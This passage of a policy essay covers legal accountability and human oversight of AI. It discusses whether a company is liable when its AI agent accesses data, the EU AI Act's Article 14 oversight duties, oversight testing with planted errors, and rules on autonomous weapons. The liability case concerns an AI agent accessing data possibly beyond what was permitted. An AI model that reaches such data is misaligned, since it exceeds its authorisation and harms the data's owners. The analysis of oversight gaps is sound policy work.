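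Under the same Code, a company can sometimes be guilty even if no employee is, because prosecutors can rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. They would still need to connect the access itself to the company, perhaps by treating the decision to launch the agent as the act that caused it. The access may also not be an offence at all, because data counts as restricted only if it sits behind an access control, such as a login, and a page open to anyone does not. The case is therefore a better test of how regulators treat AI companies than of whether anybody committed a crime.

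### A duty to keep someone watching

Liability applies after harm has occurred, but the EU's AI Act also tries to ensure that somebody is in a position to prevent it. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A separate article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

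This list covers most of what a supervisor needs, except time. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum number of decisions per hour, so a reviewer who can read only a fifth of what a system does might still have every power on the list. The article does require that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. That helps, but the testers in Anthropic's study would probably have needed more than a warning.

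The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the driverless taxi in the example, because the EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle legislation.

The postponement gives companies time to work out what "effectively" means, and they will probably need it. A company could meet the literal requirement by hiring one person and giving them a stop button. But to fulfill its purpose, the company would have to test whether that person notices planted errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, and change the arrangement if they don't.

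### Weapons

The rules for weapons also don't specify exactly how much a person must do. The 2023 edition of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and those who authorise or use them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

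"Judgment" is a weaker requirement than "control". A commander could study the area, decide that an attack was lawful and launch a weapon that nobody could recall. The commander might well have exercised appropriate judgment, but would have no more control over the weapon in flight than Dennett's gunner has over a shell.

Countries that want stricter rules have mostly worked through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, which the convention's review conference was due to consider in November 2026. Draft text from 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would add "control", a word the American directive leaves out. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block the addition. "Context-appropriate" would also leave nearly as much room for argument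 as the directive's "appropriate levels".

The convention's members did agree on a set of non-binding guiding principles in 2019. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Florida can call software the operator of a taxi because the taxi still has an owner and an insurer who can pay. Insurance is a poor substitute for personal responsibility in a war crimes case, where a court would need to identify a particular person who knew enough about the weapon to be guilty.
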